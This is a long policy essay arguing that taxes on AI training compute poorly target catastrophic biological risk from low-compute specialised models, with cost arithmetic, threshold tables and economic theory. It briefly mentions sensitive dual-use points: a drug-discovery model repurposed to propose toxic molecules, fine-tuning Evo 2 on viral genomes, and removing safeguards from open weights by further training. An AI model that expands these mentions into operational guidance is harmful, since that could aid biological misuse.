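# Why taxes may be the wrong instrument for catastrophic risk from low-compute AI models

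## The risk, the tax and the alternatives

Developers train an AI model by running many calculations on data and adjusting the model until its outputs improve. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). A tax on training compute would charge developers for those operations. One purpose of the tax might be to lower the chance that AI helps cause a catastrophe, such as a deliberately started pandemic.

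The amount of compute used to train a model may be a poor guide to its catastrophic risk. A large general model, like those behind commercial chatbots, might take about 10^26 FLOP to train. A specialised model, built for a single domain such as protein or genome sequences, might take about 10^22 FLOP, ten thousand times less. Models trained with about that much compute are called low-compute models, and they fall below the thresholds that AI laws usually set.

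Suppose a developer rents chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost $2.50 an hour (both round figures, assumed for illustration). Training the specialised model would take about 7,000 chip-hours and cost about $17,000, while training the general model would cost about $170 million. A tax that doubled the price of compute would add about $170 million to the cost of the general model but only about $17,000 to the cost of the specialised one, which a university department could cover with a modest research grant.

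This arithmetic doesn't show whether the smaller model is dangerous. Many biological models serve medicine and basic research, and how hazard varies with compute has to be measured. But if even a few models of that size could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, a tax on compute would hardly discourage anyone from training them.

### Why compute looks like a good thing to tax

The economic case for such a tax starts from the idea of an externality, a cost that falls on third parties instead of the people who cause it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who used factory smoke as an example in 1920. The factory's owner pays for coal and labour but not for the neighbours' dirty air, so the market produces too much smoke. A corrective, or Pigouvian, tax charges the owner the cost that one more unit of the activity imposes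 on everyone else. For a risk, that cost is an expected value. If one more unit raises the probability of a disaster by Δp, and the disaster would cost H, the right tax per unit is Δp × H.

Faivre and Cen explain that firms can respond to a corrective tax by doing less of the taxed activity, switching to something else, or raising their prices, which cuts demand. Switching helps only if it lowers total harm and does not just move the harm to where the tax no longer applies. Under a compute tax, a developer who wants a smaller tax bill will train smaller or narrower models. A tax meant to prevent a biological catastrophe does not help if the narrower model is the one that helps a person alter a virus.

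The tax base is what a government measures and taxes. Faivre and Cen argue that the base for a corrective tax should be verifiable through records or reports, close to the harm, and something the taxpayer can reduce. Compute does well on verification because a developer has to book the chips in advance and so knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. Several current bills would instead tax tokens, the small chunks of data that a language model reads and writes. Tokens are easier to redefine than arithmetic operations. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, point out that each company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can yield different counts on different models, and the company can change the definition later.

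Successive generations of general models have also used more compute and been able to do more, including more dangerous things. A government that cannot measure danger directly therefore has some reason to use compute as a stand-in.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that a legislature could define taxable compute at all. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), he asks whether the definition would include a chip that renders a video game, or a laptop running code. He predicts that any wording will be either narrow enough for firms to avoid by relabeling or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. He also argues that Pigou's principle could justify a subsidy instead of a tax, because compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and may bring benefits to outsiders that its buyers do not capture. He is cautious about that conclusion,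 since he distrusts arguments from externalities in general. But the argument matters for catastrophic risk, because the same operation on the same chip can go into a weather model or a virology model. A uniform tax rate would have to reflect the average net harm across all uses, which may be close to zero or negative even if a handful of models do very large harm.

### Licensing, control of data, and liability

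A government worried about these models has instruments other than a compute tax. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI industry into seven stages, from chipmakers through data suppliers and model developers to end users, and a law can apply to any of them. A compute tax works through the chips, while the three main alternatives work at other stages.

Under licensing, nobody may begin an activity, such as training a model on viral genomes or publishing such a model, until a regulator grants permission. The regulator sets conditions, and an applicant who cannot meet them may not go ahead, however much money they have.

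Controlled data access limits who may obtain or train on dangerous datasets, and under what supervision. The rationale is that a specialised model learns most of its domain knowledge from a fairly small dataset. Someone without measurements of what makes a virus spread more easily will find it harder to train a model to predict transmissibility, even with plenty of compute.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It also helps prevent harm, because a developer who expects to pay damages has a reason to take care. That reason is weaker if the developer is judgment-proof, which means unable to pay what a court could award. A small company or university laboratory held liable for a pandemic would owe many times what it could pay.

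Some of these instruments act before harm and others after it, a distinction that is also the first of the seven design factors Curl and Rozenshtein list. The instruments also differ in whether they set prices or quantities. A price instrument sets what an activity costs and lets people choose how much of it to do, while a quantity instrument sets how much the law allows, which can be none. The table adds a cap on compute, a legal limit on the size of a training run, because comparing it with the tax helps separate two objections that people often treat as one.

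| Instrument | When it acts | Price or limit | What it means for a specialised model of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on training compute | Before harm | Price | A small payment |
| Cap on training compute | Before harm | Limit | Nothing, unless the cap is extremely low |
| Licensing | Before harm | Limit | Permission needed, if the licence covers the model's domain |
| Controlled data access | Before harm | Limit | Some data unavailable, or available only under supervision |
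| Liability | After harm | Price | Damages, up to what the developer can pay |

The sorting is approximate. A tax so high that nobody can pay it is a ban in practice, and a licence with a large fee puts a price on the activity. A limit can also come after harm, as when a regulator orders a product off the market, but a recall does little once thousands of people have copied a model's files.

### Two complaints about the tax

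The first complaint is that compute is the wrong tax base. If danger in biology depends more on the data and the domain than on the number of operations, a tax on operations falls on the wrong developers. Raising the rate does not help, because it adds large costs to big general models long before it matters to a developer with a $17,000 training run. A rate that climbs with size, which Faivre and Cen list among the ordinary design options, makes the mismatch worse. If the charge per operation rose in proportion to the size of the run, a schedule that charged $170 million for the general model would charge less than $2 for the specialised one.

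This objection is about how the tax is targeted, so in principle a government could answer it by redesigning the tax. It might tax a model's release instead of its training, or adopt a domain-differentiated tax, whose rate depends on the model's field and is higher for virology than for weather. It is unclear whether officials could draw such lines in practice.

The second complaint is that a price is the wrong kind of control for catastrophic harm, whatever the tax base, because anyone who pays can go ahead. A tax suits factory smoke because the harm comes in small daily amounts, officials can watch it and adjust the rate, and the firms that can cut smoke cheaply will do most of the cutting. A catastrophe may never happen, or may happen only once, so officials cannot adjust the rate by watching the harm. If one did happen, the government could not raise the rate and try again, and the revenue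 could not undo the harm. Faivre and Cen, who favour AI taxes on the whole, concede much of this. They note that firms may treat a tax as a fee and carry on, and that the worry is most serious where harms are irreversible even with compensation, as with unsafe AI development.

One argument for a tax is that a ban may be too strong a response, while pricing an activity keeps its benefits. This is persuasive for protein models as a class, because banning them would do great harm to medicine. It is much less persuasive for a model distinguished mainly by its skill at predicting which mutations make a virus more transmissible, because the benefits of letting developers who pay the tax proceed would have to be very large to justify the risk.

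The cap on compute shows that the complaints about prices and about the base are independent. A rich developer cannot pay to exceed a cap, so the complaint about prices does not apply. The complaint about the base still does, because a model of 10^22 FLOP passes under any cap that leaves room for ordinary general models. A well-aimed tax on virology models reaches the right developers but lets them pay and proceed. Licensing those models would in principle meet both complaints, but it would require a regulator who can tell which models need a licence. Liability is also a price, so the complaint about prices applies to it. It cannot have the wrong base in the same way, because damages follow the harm itself.

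### AI taxes in 2026

Interest in taxing AI grew quickly during 2026, but very little of it concerned catastrophic risk. The fullest catalogue of options for the United States is *34 Ways to Tax AI* by Asad Ramzanali (2026) of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group. He groups the options into taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation, and general reforms such as a wealth tax. The aims he gives are to raise revenue, make profitable companies pay a fair share, compensate communities near data centres, reduce layoffs and speculative investment, and limit concentrated power. None of the 34 headings mentions training compute or catastrophic risk.

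The bills in Congress follow the same pattern. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and colleagues introduced in August, would charge large AI companies on the value of their tokens or their revenue from AI services, whichever brings in more. Because its rates would move with unemployment, the tax is plainly an instrument for the labour market. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the rates start at 2% and 3% while unemployment is at or below 5% and increase as unemployment rises, and that the money would pay for jobs in fields such as construction and child care.

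Data centres are the other common target. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes a bill from Representative Andrea Salinas that would put one cent on each kilowatt-hour used by data centres with more than a megawatt of capacity. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. If each chip in the earlier example draws about a kilowatt with its cooling, the tax on the specialised model would be around $70. Leddy also covers a white paper in which Senator Ron Wyden proposed ending tax breaks for data centres and taxing their operators' gross receipts. In October he followed it with proposals on wage security and on what data centres contribute, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Virginia's lawmakers have gone further than Congress and approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first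 American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

The bill that sounds most like a compute tax is Senator Mark Kelly's, which would set up a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities (Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Leahey (2026) observed that the bill puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data, which measures the volume of data, not the number of operations.

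Even debates specifically about compute taxes are mostly about jobs. Albrecht quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who called a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, mention global security among the worries behind the proposals, but they find that many supporters just want to raise money for displaced workers. They also point out that a tax can't sharply reduce an activity and still raise much revenue from it. This conflict would be acute for a safety tax. If it stopped people from building dangerous biological models, it would bring in almost nothing, so few legislators looking for revenue would support it.

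In June, before lawmakers introduced the Casar, Salinas and Kelly bills, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported little momentum behind the dozens of AI bills already in Congress. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, argued that a tax would slow American development and send it abroad. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

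Faivre and Cen are unusual in matching a tax to catastrophic risk. They treat such risk as an externality, because private firms capture the gains from advanced models while the danger spreads across society and future generations. They suggest an excess-profit or windfall tax, which applies only to profits above some ordinary level, for what they call "large model" risks, among which they include biological ones. They acknowledge that such a tax does not distinguish good uses from bad or price any particular harm at the margin, so it mainly raises money from the firms that gain most. They considered tying liability for the tax to training compute or parameter counts instead, but judged those thresholds brittle because firms would restructure to stay just below them.

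The suggestion makes some sense for a large commercial developer, but almost none for the developer of a low-compute biological model, which may be a university group or a young company with no profits. With no excess profits to tax, it would owe nothing, whereas a compute tax would at least have collected the $17,000.

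## Measurements: how training compute relates to hazard

The earlier example of 10^22 FLOP falls well within the range of real biological models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (April 2026) covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their known training compute ranges from 10^17 FLOP, which the chip in that example could perform in about four minutes, to 10^24. The largest general models use roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the largest biological ones.

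Among the large biological models, Evo 2 has some of the fullest public documentation. The Arc Institute, a non-profit, built it with Stanford University, the chipmaker NVIDIA and others. It learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text, and researchers use it to predict the effects of mutations and to generate new sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens of training data, where each token is one letter of DNA. A common rule of thumb for such models is:

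training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Evo 2 this gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Biohub's *ESM3* reports more than 10^24 FLOP for the protein model of the same name, which has 98 billion parameters.

ESM3's main successor is smaller. In May 2026 Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, released ESMC, trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. The announcement gives no compute figure, but Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the largest version has 6 billion parameters. If the average sequence is 300 amino acids long, one pass through the data would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP and ten passes about 3 × 10^23, well below ESM3's training compute. Biohub's researchers used ESMFold2, a design tool that uses ESMC's output, to design small proteins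 to bind to targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests 36% to 88% of these designs worked, so useful design ability evidently does not require a record amount of compute.

More compute helps when the data stay the same. Neurohive reports that the quality of ESMC's internal representations of proteins rose steadily with training compute. But Epoch AI judges that data hold biological models back more than compute does, and suspects that compute matters even less for abilities related to misuse. Evo 2, for example, came from one of the largest training runs in biology, but its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between the model's scores and how well proteins from human viruses function, so it had little skill at a task that worries biosecurity researchers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data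 of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) likewise ties dangerous capabilities to the type of data used in training.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers got a drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. They did this by changing the model's objective, which no tax on training compute would have captured.

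### Rating the tools directly

The most systematic attempt to rate hazard is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced in 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. It found 1,131 tools (890 by searching the literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 by targeted searches), though Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107. The team shortlisted 367 tools that might be at the frontier of capability and chose 57 of them for detailed assessment, aiming for a mix of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse. It gave each of the 57 a score that combined its capabilities relevant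 to misuse with its maturity and availability.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* placed 13 of the 57 tools in its top class, Red, for which it recommends action. Several of these could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 tools were Amber, meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

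The headline figure of 23% Red can mislead because the team selected the 57 assessed tools for their advanced capabilities. The Red tools make up only about 1% of all those found, although nobody assessed the other 1,074 in the same depth. The figure for openness also partly reflects the scoring, since availability raises a tool's score and makes open tools more likely to be rated Red. More informatively, Chan and colleagues report that the Index found no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and its accessibility, which suggests that developers have not been holding back the more dangerous tools.

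The Index did not score compute, and outsiders cannot add it because the Index does not name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, think the Index withheld the names deliberately, to avoid drawing attention to the most dangerous tools. Outsiders therefore cannot match the Index's ratings to Epoch AI's compute figures and calculate the correlation. The case that compute predicts biological hazard poorly is strong, but it rests on indirect evidence: the importance of data, individual examples such as Evo 2, and Zakaria's observation that developers can build many of these tools with modest compute and open data.

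The same surveys show who would have to pay a tax or apply for a licence. Epoch AI found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, followed by research institutes and companies. Companies account for a much larger share of the 72 models it classed as notable, which include the models behind general chatbots. Epoch AI has data on organisations for only about 72% of its models, and has little information on what drug companies build for their own use. The United States and China account for most of the models, but Zakaria counts developers in 76 countries for the full set of tools and in 24 for the 57 finalists, which makes it hard for any single government to cover them.

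Epoch AI found documented safeguards against misuse for 95% of the leading general language models but for only 1.4% of the other models in its database. About 23% of all the models have weights (trained parameters) that anyone can download. Once a model's weights are public, users can often remove its safeguards by training it further.

Ratings like these show what experts think a tool could contribute to misuse and how easily a stranger could obtain it. They do not give the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people want to cause one and whether they have the laboratory, materials and skill. The ratings also go out of date quickly, since most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND acknowledges that such assessments are mostly static and is building an observatory to update them continuously.

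### What the legal thresholds would catch

In October 2023, a US executive order set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that developers above the lower threshold had to tell the government about their cybersecurity, their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do something dangerous) and other work on risk. They did not need permission to proceed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

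The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places additional duties on the developer. California's SB 53 places obligations on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Manlangit and colleagues note that SB 53 is not specific to biosecurity and does not directly address models that design proteins.

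| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | US line for biological sequences, 10^23 (revoked) | EU, 10^25 | California, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model in the earlier example | 10^22 | Below | Below | Below |
| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | Perhaps 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 | Unclear | Below | Below |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | About 10^23 | On the line | Below | Below |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Over 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
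| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
| Largest general models | About 10^26 or more | Does not apply | Above | Near or above |

The European and Californian thresholds cover none of the biological models in the table, though growth in training compute might eventually change that. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading protein language models had grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with a wide margin of error. At that pace, a successor to Evo 2 would pass the EU threshold after about 14 months. But ESMC went against this trend, and a small model can be worrying even if it is far below the threshold.

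The American threshold was the only one of the three designed for biology, but it would still have missed most biology models. By the rule of thumb above, a model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as many as Evo 2 used. Most models in Epoch AI's survey are too small to reach the threshold with a realistic amount of data. The wording also excluded models of any size that were not trained on biological sequences. These include models trained on ChEMBL, a database of small molecules that is the third most used training dataset in the survey.

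A compute tax would affect developers at the top of this range. Epoch AI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs in the high millions of dollars, several times what the round prices in the earlier example imply, so a tax that doubled the price of compute would hurt the developers of Evo 2 or ESM3. The tax would therefore fall most heavily on the developers who took the most care. Both teams filtered pathogen-related sequences out of the training data for the versions they released openly, which very few other developers in the field have done.

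Lowering the threshold, or raising the tax on small runs, could also burden legitimate users of compute. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated the compute needed to run several harmful campaigns with small models, including disinformation and voice-cloning fraud, and compared it with legitimate work such as transcribing calls, training recommendation systems and predicting protein structures. Each of the legitimate tasks needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. Puri studied digital harms, and the compute for running models more than for training them, so his figures do not transfer directly to biology. But the same problem probably arises there, because a protein model for medicine and one for misuse can be the same size.

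Researchers disagree about compute thresholds in general. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some favour well-designed thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures. *Beyond Training* (2026) defends them as a first screen for models that may be highly capable. That seems right for general models, but a threshold of 10^25 does not catch any biology models.

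### Why less compute buys the same ability each year

Any fixed threshold or tax rate also becomes less effective over time, because developers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Puri collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open language models and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% across six tests fell about tenfold in a year. Size is not the same as training compute, since developers often train small models on more data, and some models may have been tuned to the tests. Still, the compute needed for a given level of performance is clearly falling. If the compute needed for some ability falls tenfold, the tax on acquiring that ability falls tenfold too, unless the legislature keeps raising the rate.

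Further training of existing models is a bigger problem. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that it typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training. For the large version of Evo 2, 1% would be about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or some $38,000 at the prices in the earlier example. Whoever fine-tunes the model would owe tax only on the compute used for fine-tuning. They could also add data that the original developer left out, as researchers have already done with Evo 2 and viral genomes.

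About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey started from an existing model, 58 of them from versions of a single family, ESM-2. A law could add the original model's compute to the fine-tuner's own, which would put a modified Evo 2 above 10^23 but still far below 10^25. A model built on a smaller base might not reach even 10^23.

This gives some reason to pay attention to large open models, since one of them can become the starting point for dozens of others. But a tax on the original training run is a weak way to address this, because the developer pays only once, and the amount is the same whether the weights stay on a private server or anyone can download them.

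Letting a model work longer on a problem, or generate many answers and keep the best, can improve its results without further training. *Beyond Training* found that none of the threshold regimes it compared attaches any duty to the compute used for this. Brixi and colleagues used this approach with Evo 2, searching through candidate sequences as the model generated them to find ones with the features they wanted.

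### How large is the danger from specialised models?

The argument so far assumes that specialised models are dangerous enough to be worth controlling, which some researchers doubt. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns about AI and biological risk. A model that designs a molecule helps with only one step in making a weapon, and the paper called for analysis of the whole process from an idea to a working weapon, including materials, skills and facilities.

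The best evidence for this view comes from trials with people. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled parts of the work needed to produce a virus. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not make them significantly more likely to complete the tasks, though they got somewhat further with the intermediate steps. In a separate study of work done entirely on computers, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The main obstacle therefore seems to be the laboratory work. This is relevant to specialised models too, because someone must still make and test the digital designs they produce.

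It is uncertain how reassuring the trial is. It tested novices using general models that are now more than a year old, whereas a specialised model is more likely to help someone with laboratory training. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis arguing that people overstate the barrier of practical know-how and that newer models can accurately guide a user through difficult procedures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluations usually test one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several, so it is unclear whether the evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

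Evidence on what the specialised models can design is also mixed. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. However, the successful designs appear to have stayed close to known viruses, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that was shown to work. Spreading between people, causing disease and evading immunity are separate traits, and a dangerous agent would probably need several of them at once.

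The other dispute is over which kind of model to worry about. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) argues that language models mainly lower the barriers to misuse for people without expertise, while biological design tools extend what experts can do and so may increase the worst possible harm. Much of the later debate uses this distinction. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that the specialised tools may pose the greater risk and will probably need their own policies. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers the most immediate danger and attributes them to both language models and open biological tools.

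If general models are the main danger, compute is a better tax base than the figures for biology suggest, because those models need enormous training runs and their developers are few and easy to find. But general and specialised models are becoming harder to separate. Chan and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's general model, has designed proteins on its own that bound to their targets in laboratory tests. General AI agents can also operate specialised tools, so a person may no longer need to know how the tools work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little research on how much this adds to the risk.

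With such a combination, a compute tax would fall almost entirely on the company behind the agent. The developer of the specialised tool would owe nothing if the tool already existed when the tax took effect. In August 2026 RAND recommended protecting biological tools and datasets as well as placing controls on the leading AI companies, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

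## Theory: why one tax rate cannot control two different risks

A tax on training compute affects large general models and low-compute models very differently, though either kind might contribute to a catastrophe. Whether one tax can manage both risks is a case of an older question in economics about how many policies a government needs to reach a given number of goals.

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen addressed this problem in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), with goals such as full employment and balanced trade in mind. In *The theory of economic policy*, Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) state his rule that a government can reach its targets if it has as many independent instruments as independent targets. A target is the value the government wants an outcome to take, and an instrument is something it sets directly, such as a tax rate.

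With two targets and two instruments, the rule concerns a pair of linear equations:

y1 = u1 + a·z1 + b·z2

y2 = u2 + c·z1 + d·z2

Here y1 and y2 are the outcomes, z1 and z2 are the settings of the instruments, and u1 and u2 are the outcomes without any policy. The coefficients a, b, c and d give the change in an outcome from one more unit of an instrument. The government substitutes its targets for y1 and y2 and solves for z1 and z2. There is exactly one solution as long as ad − bc is not zero. Without z2 there are two equations in one unknown, and usually no value of z1 satisfies both. In an article in *Econometrica*, Tinbergen distinguished inconsistent policies, where the chosen instruments cannot reach all the targets together, from indeterminate ones, where the government has to specify its aims more exactly.

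The rule holds under fairly strict conditions. The targets must be fixed numbers that the government wants to hit exactly. The government must know the coefficients, and they must not change when it acts. The instruments must also be linearly independent, which for two instruments means that the effects of one are not a multiple of the effects of the other. Acocella and colleagues point out that having enough instruments is necessary, and becomes sufficient when the instruments are independent.

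### A worked example

Suppose an official index puts the risk from the largest general models (frontier risk) at 100 and the risk from low-compute models at 50. The government wants to bring them down to 60 and 10. Its only instrument is a compute tax, t, and the effects are:

frontier risk = 100 − 4t

low-compute risk = 50 − 0.1t

These numbers are invented for illustration. The tax has forty times as much effect on frontier risk as on risk from low-compute models because it adds so little to the cost of a small training run.

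A tax of t = 10 lowers frontier risk to the intended 60 but leaves low-compute risk at 49. Lowering low-compute risk to 10 would require a tax of t = 400. In the equation, frontier risk already reaches zero at t = 25, presumably because nobody trains large models any more, while low-compute risk is still 47.5.

Now add a licence for dangerous specialised models. Let s be its strictness, and let each unit of strictness lower low-compute risk by 8:

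low-compute risk = 50 − 0.1t − 8s

The tax stays at 10, and the licence has to remove the remaining 39 points, so s = 39/8 = 4.875.

The tax may also have side effects. If large training runs become expensive, some developers will turn to small specialised models instead, so that each unit of tax raises low-compute risk by 0.3:

low-compute risk = 50 + 0.3t − 8s

With t = 10 and no licence, low-compute risk would be 53, higher than if the government had done nothing. The licence must now remove 43 points, so s = 5.375. Both targets can still be met, but the licensing agency must know the tax rate to decide how strict to be. The tax authority can ignore the licence, because in this example the licence has no effect on frontier risk.

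| Policy | Frontier risk | Low-compute risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 |
| Tax of 10 | 60 | 49 |
| Tax of 25 | 0 | 47.5 |
| Tax of 10, licence of 4.875 | 60 | 10 |
| Tax of 10, developers switch to small models | 60 | 53 |
| The same, with a licence of 5.375 | 60 | 10 |

A second instrument helps only if it affects the two risks in a different ratio from the first. Suppose the government adds a tax on chips, c, instead of a licence, and each unit of it lowers frontier risk by 2 and low-compute risk by 0.05. These effects are half those of the compute tax, so any mix of the two taxes that brings frontier risk to 60 leaves low-compute risk at 49. The government still cannot control the two risks separately. Monetary and fiscal policy present the same difficulty, since both work largely through total spending and so cannot control employment and inflation separately.

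A slight difference between the instruments helps little. If each unit of the chip tax lowered low-compute risk by 0.06 instead of 0.05, the equations would have a solution, but it would require a chip tax of 3,900 and a compute *subsidy* of 1,940. The American proposals to tax data centres, their electricity and their chips face a similar problem. Whatever their merits for raising revenue, these taxes all fall mainly on heavy users of compute, so combining them would reduce the risk from a small virology model little more than any one of them would alone.

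### The same problem in money

The government in the example would have little reason to object if frontier risk fell below 60. If its targets are ceilings rather than exact values, a high enough tax meets both, and the Tinbergen rule no longer excludes this. The objection to relying on a single tax must then be its cost.

Suppose the tax on a training run of 10^26 FLOP is $10 million, or 10^-19 dollars per operation. At that rate, the tax on a specialised model of 10^22 FLOP is $1,000. Suppose the small model's expected harm is $100 million, for instance because it adds one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. A corrective tax on this model would need a rate of 10^-14 dollars per operation. That rate would raise the tax on the large run to $1 trillion, nearly 6,000 times the $170 million that its compute cost in the earlier example. These figures are illustrative,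 and nobody has measured the expected harm of such a model.

A tax of $1 trillion on each large training run would reduce frontier risk, but only by ending the training of large models and losing any benefits they would bring. A government could avoid this by charging a flat $100 million for every model trained with about 10^22 FLOP. But this would be a second tax, and it would charge a model that designs industrial enzymes as much as one that predicts which mutations help a virus spread.

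In Faivre and Cen's version of the usual textbook diagram, one tax rate is enough because there is a single "AI activity" with a single curve for its cost to society. Compute that serves both weather and virology models would need a separate curve for each use, and no single rate can match both.

### Many uses and one rate

The two-risk example partly assumes its conclusion, because it starts from coefficients that differ by a factor of forty. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches a similar result from a fuller model in which firms choose whether to use a new technology. According to its abstract, regulation that treats every sector alike is "helpful but generally not sufficient" for the best outcome.

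In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the technology causes damage in proportion to the technology's productivity at that point, and some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Firms consider only the damage they would bear themselves, so they switch too early.

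The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the least harmful sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper includes an example with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years if it is. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for more delay because the possible damage grows too, but if the damage is a fixed amount, faster growth calls for less delay.

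A separate tax on each sector's use of the technology can produce this ideal path. For sector i the right tax is:

tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q / (ρ − g)

The product μλ is the current chance per year of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. δ is the damage to society and γ is the part the firm bears, both as multiples of Q, the technology's productivity. Dividing by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the growth rate, turns a growing stream of yearly damage into a present value. The formula is Pigou's rule again, probability times the harm the firm ignores.

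Suppose two hypothetical sectors share the paper's values for everything except the damage. In sector A, a disaster would cost society five times the sector's output each year and the firm one times that output. In sector B, it would cost society twice the sector's output and the firm one and a half times. With μλ at 1%, η at one half, ρ at 4% and g at 2.6%, the right tax is about 143% of a year's output for sector A and 18% for sector B. No firm would pay 143%, so for now the tax keeps the technology out of sector A.

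A uniform tax gets the order wrong as well as the amounts. At any common rate, the firms with the least to lose switch first, so sector A never switches later than sector B, even though A is far more dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can reach the optimum only if the sectors that would do the most damage to society would also suffer the most themselves. Their example of a mismatch is disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Biological models probably have a similar mismatch, since a small developer would be unable to pay most of the damages after a pandemic.

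Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that sector-specific taxes require very detailed information about damages. Where a government cannot use such taxes, they propose barring the most harmful sectors from using the technology until a set date and letting the other sectors choose when to adopt it. If firms in every sector ignore some of the damage, some version of this policy always does better than no regulation. It works because it can change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, which a uniform tax cannot do. A uniform tax can still delay firms within the permitted sectors, so the best policy generally combines the two. This combination is close to the tax and licence in the worked example.

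The paper's economic model is an imperfect fit for dangerous biological AI models. Its taxes fall on the use of a technology in a sector, and a tax on training compute is even less targeted. In the economic model, the chance of a disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors adopt the technology, whereas releasing a virology model might itself make a pandemic more likely. The economic model also has no malicious users, and it relies on learning from years without a disaster, which is slow when disasters are rare. With the paper's numbers, 20 such years reduce the probability that a disaster is coming only from 20% to about 8%. But none of these differences is a reason to think that a single rate would work better for biology than it does in the economic model, and the gap between private and social damage is, if anything, probably wider for biology.

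### Whether a compute tax makes large models safer

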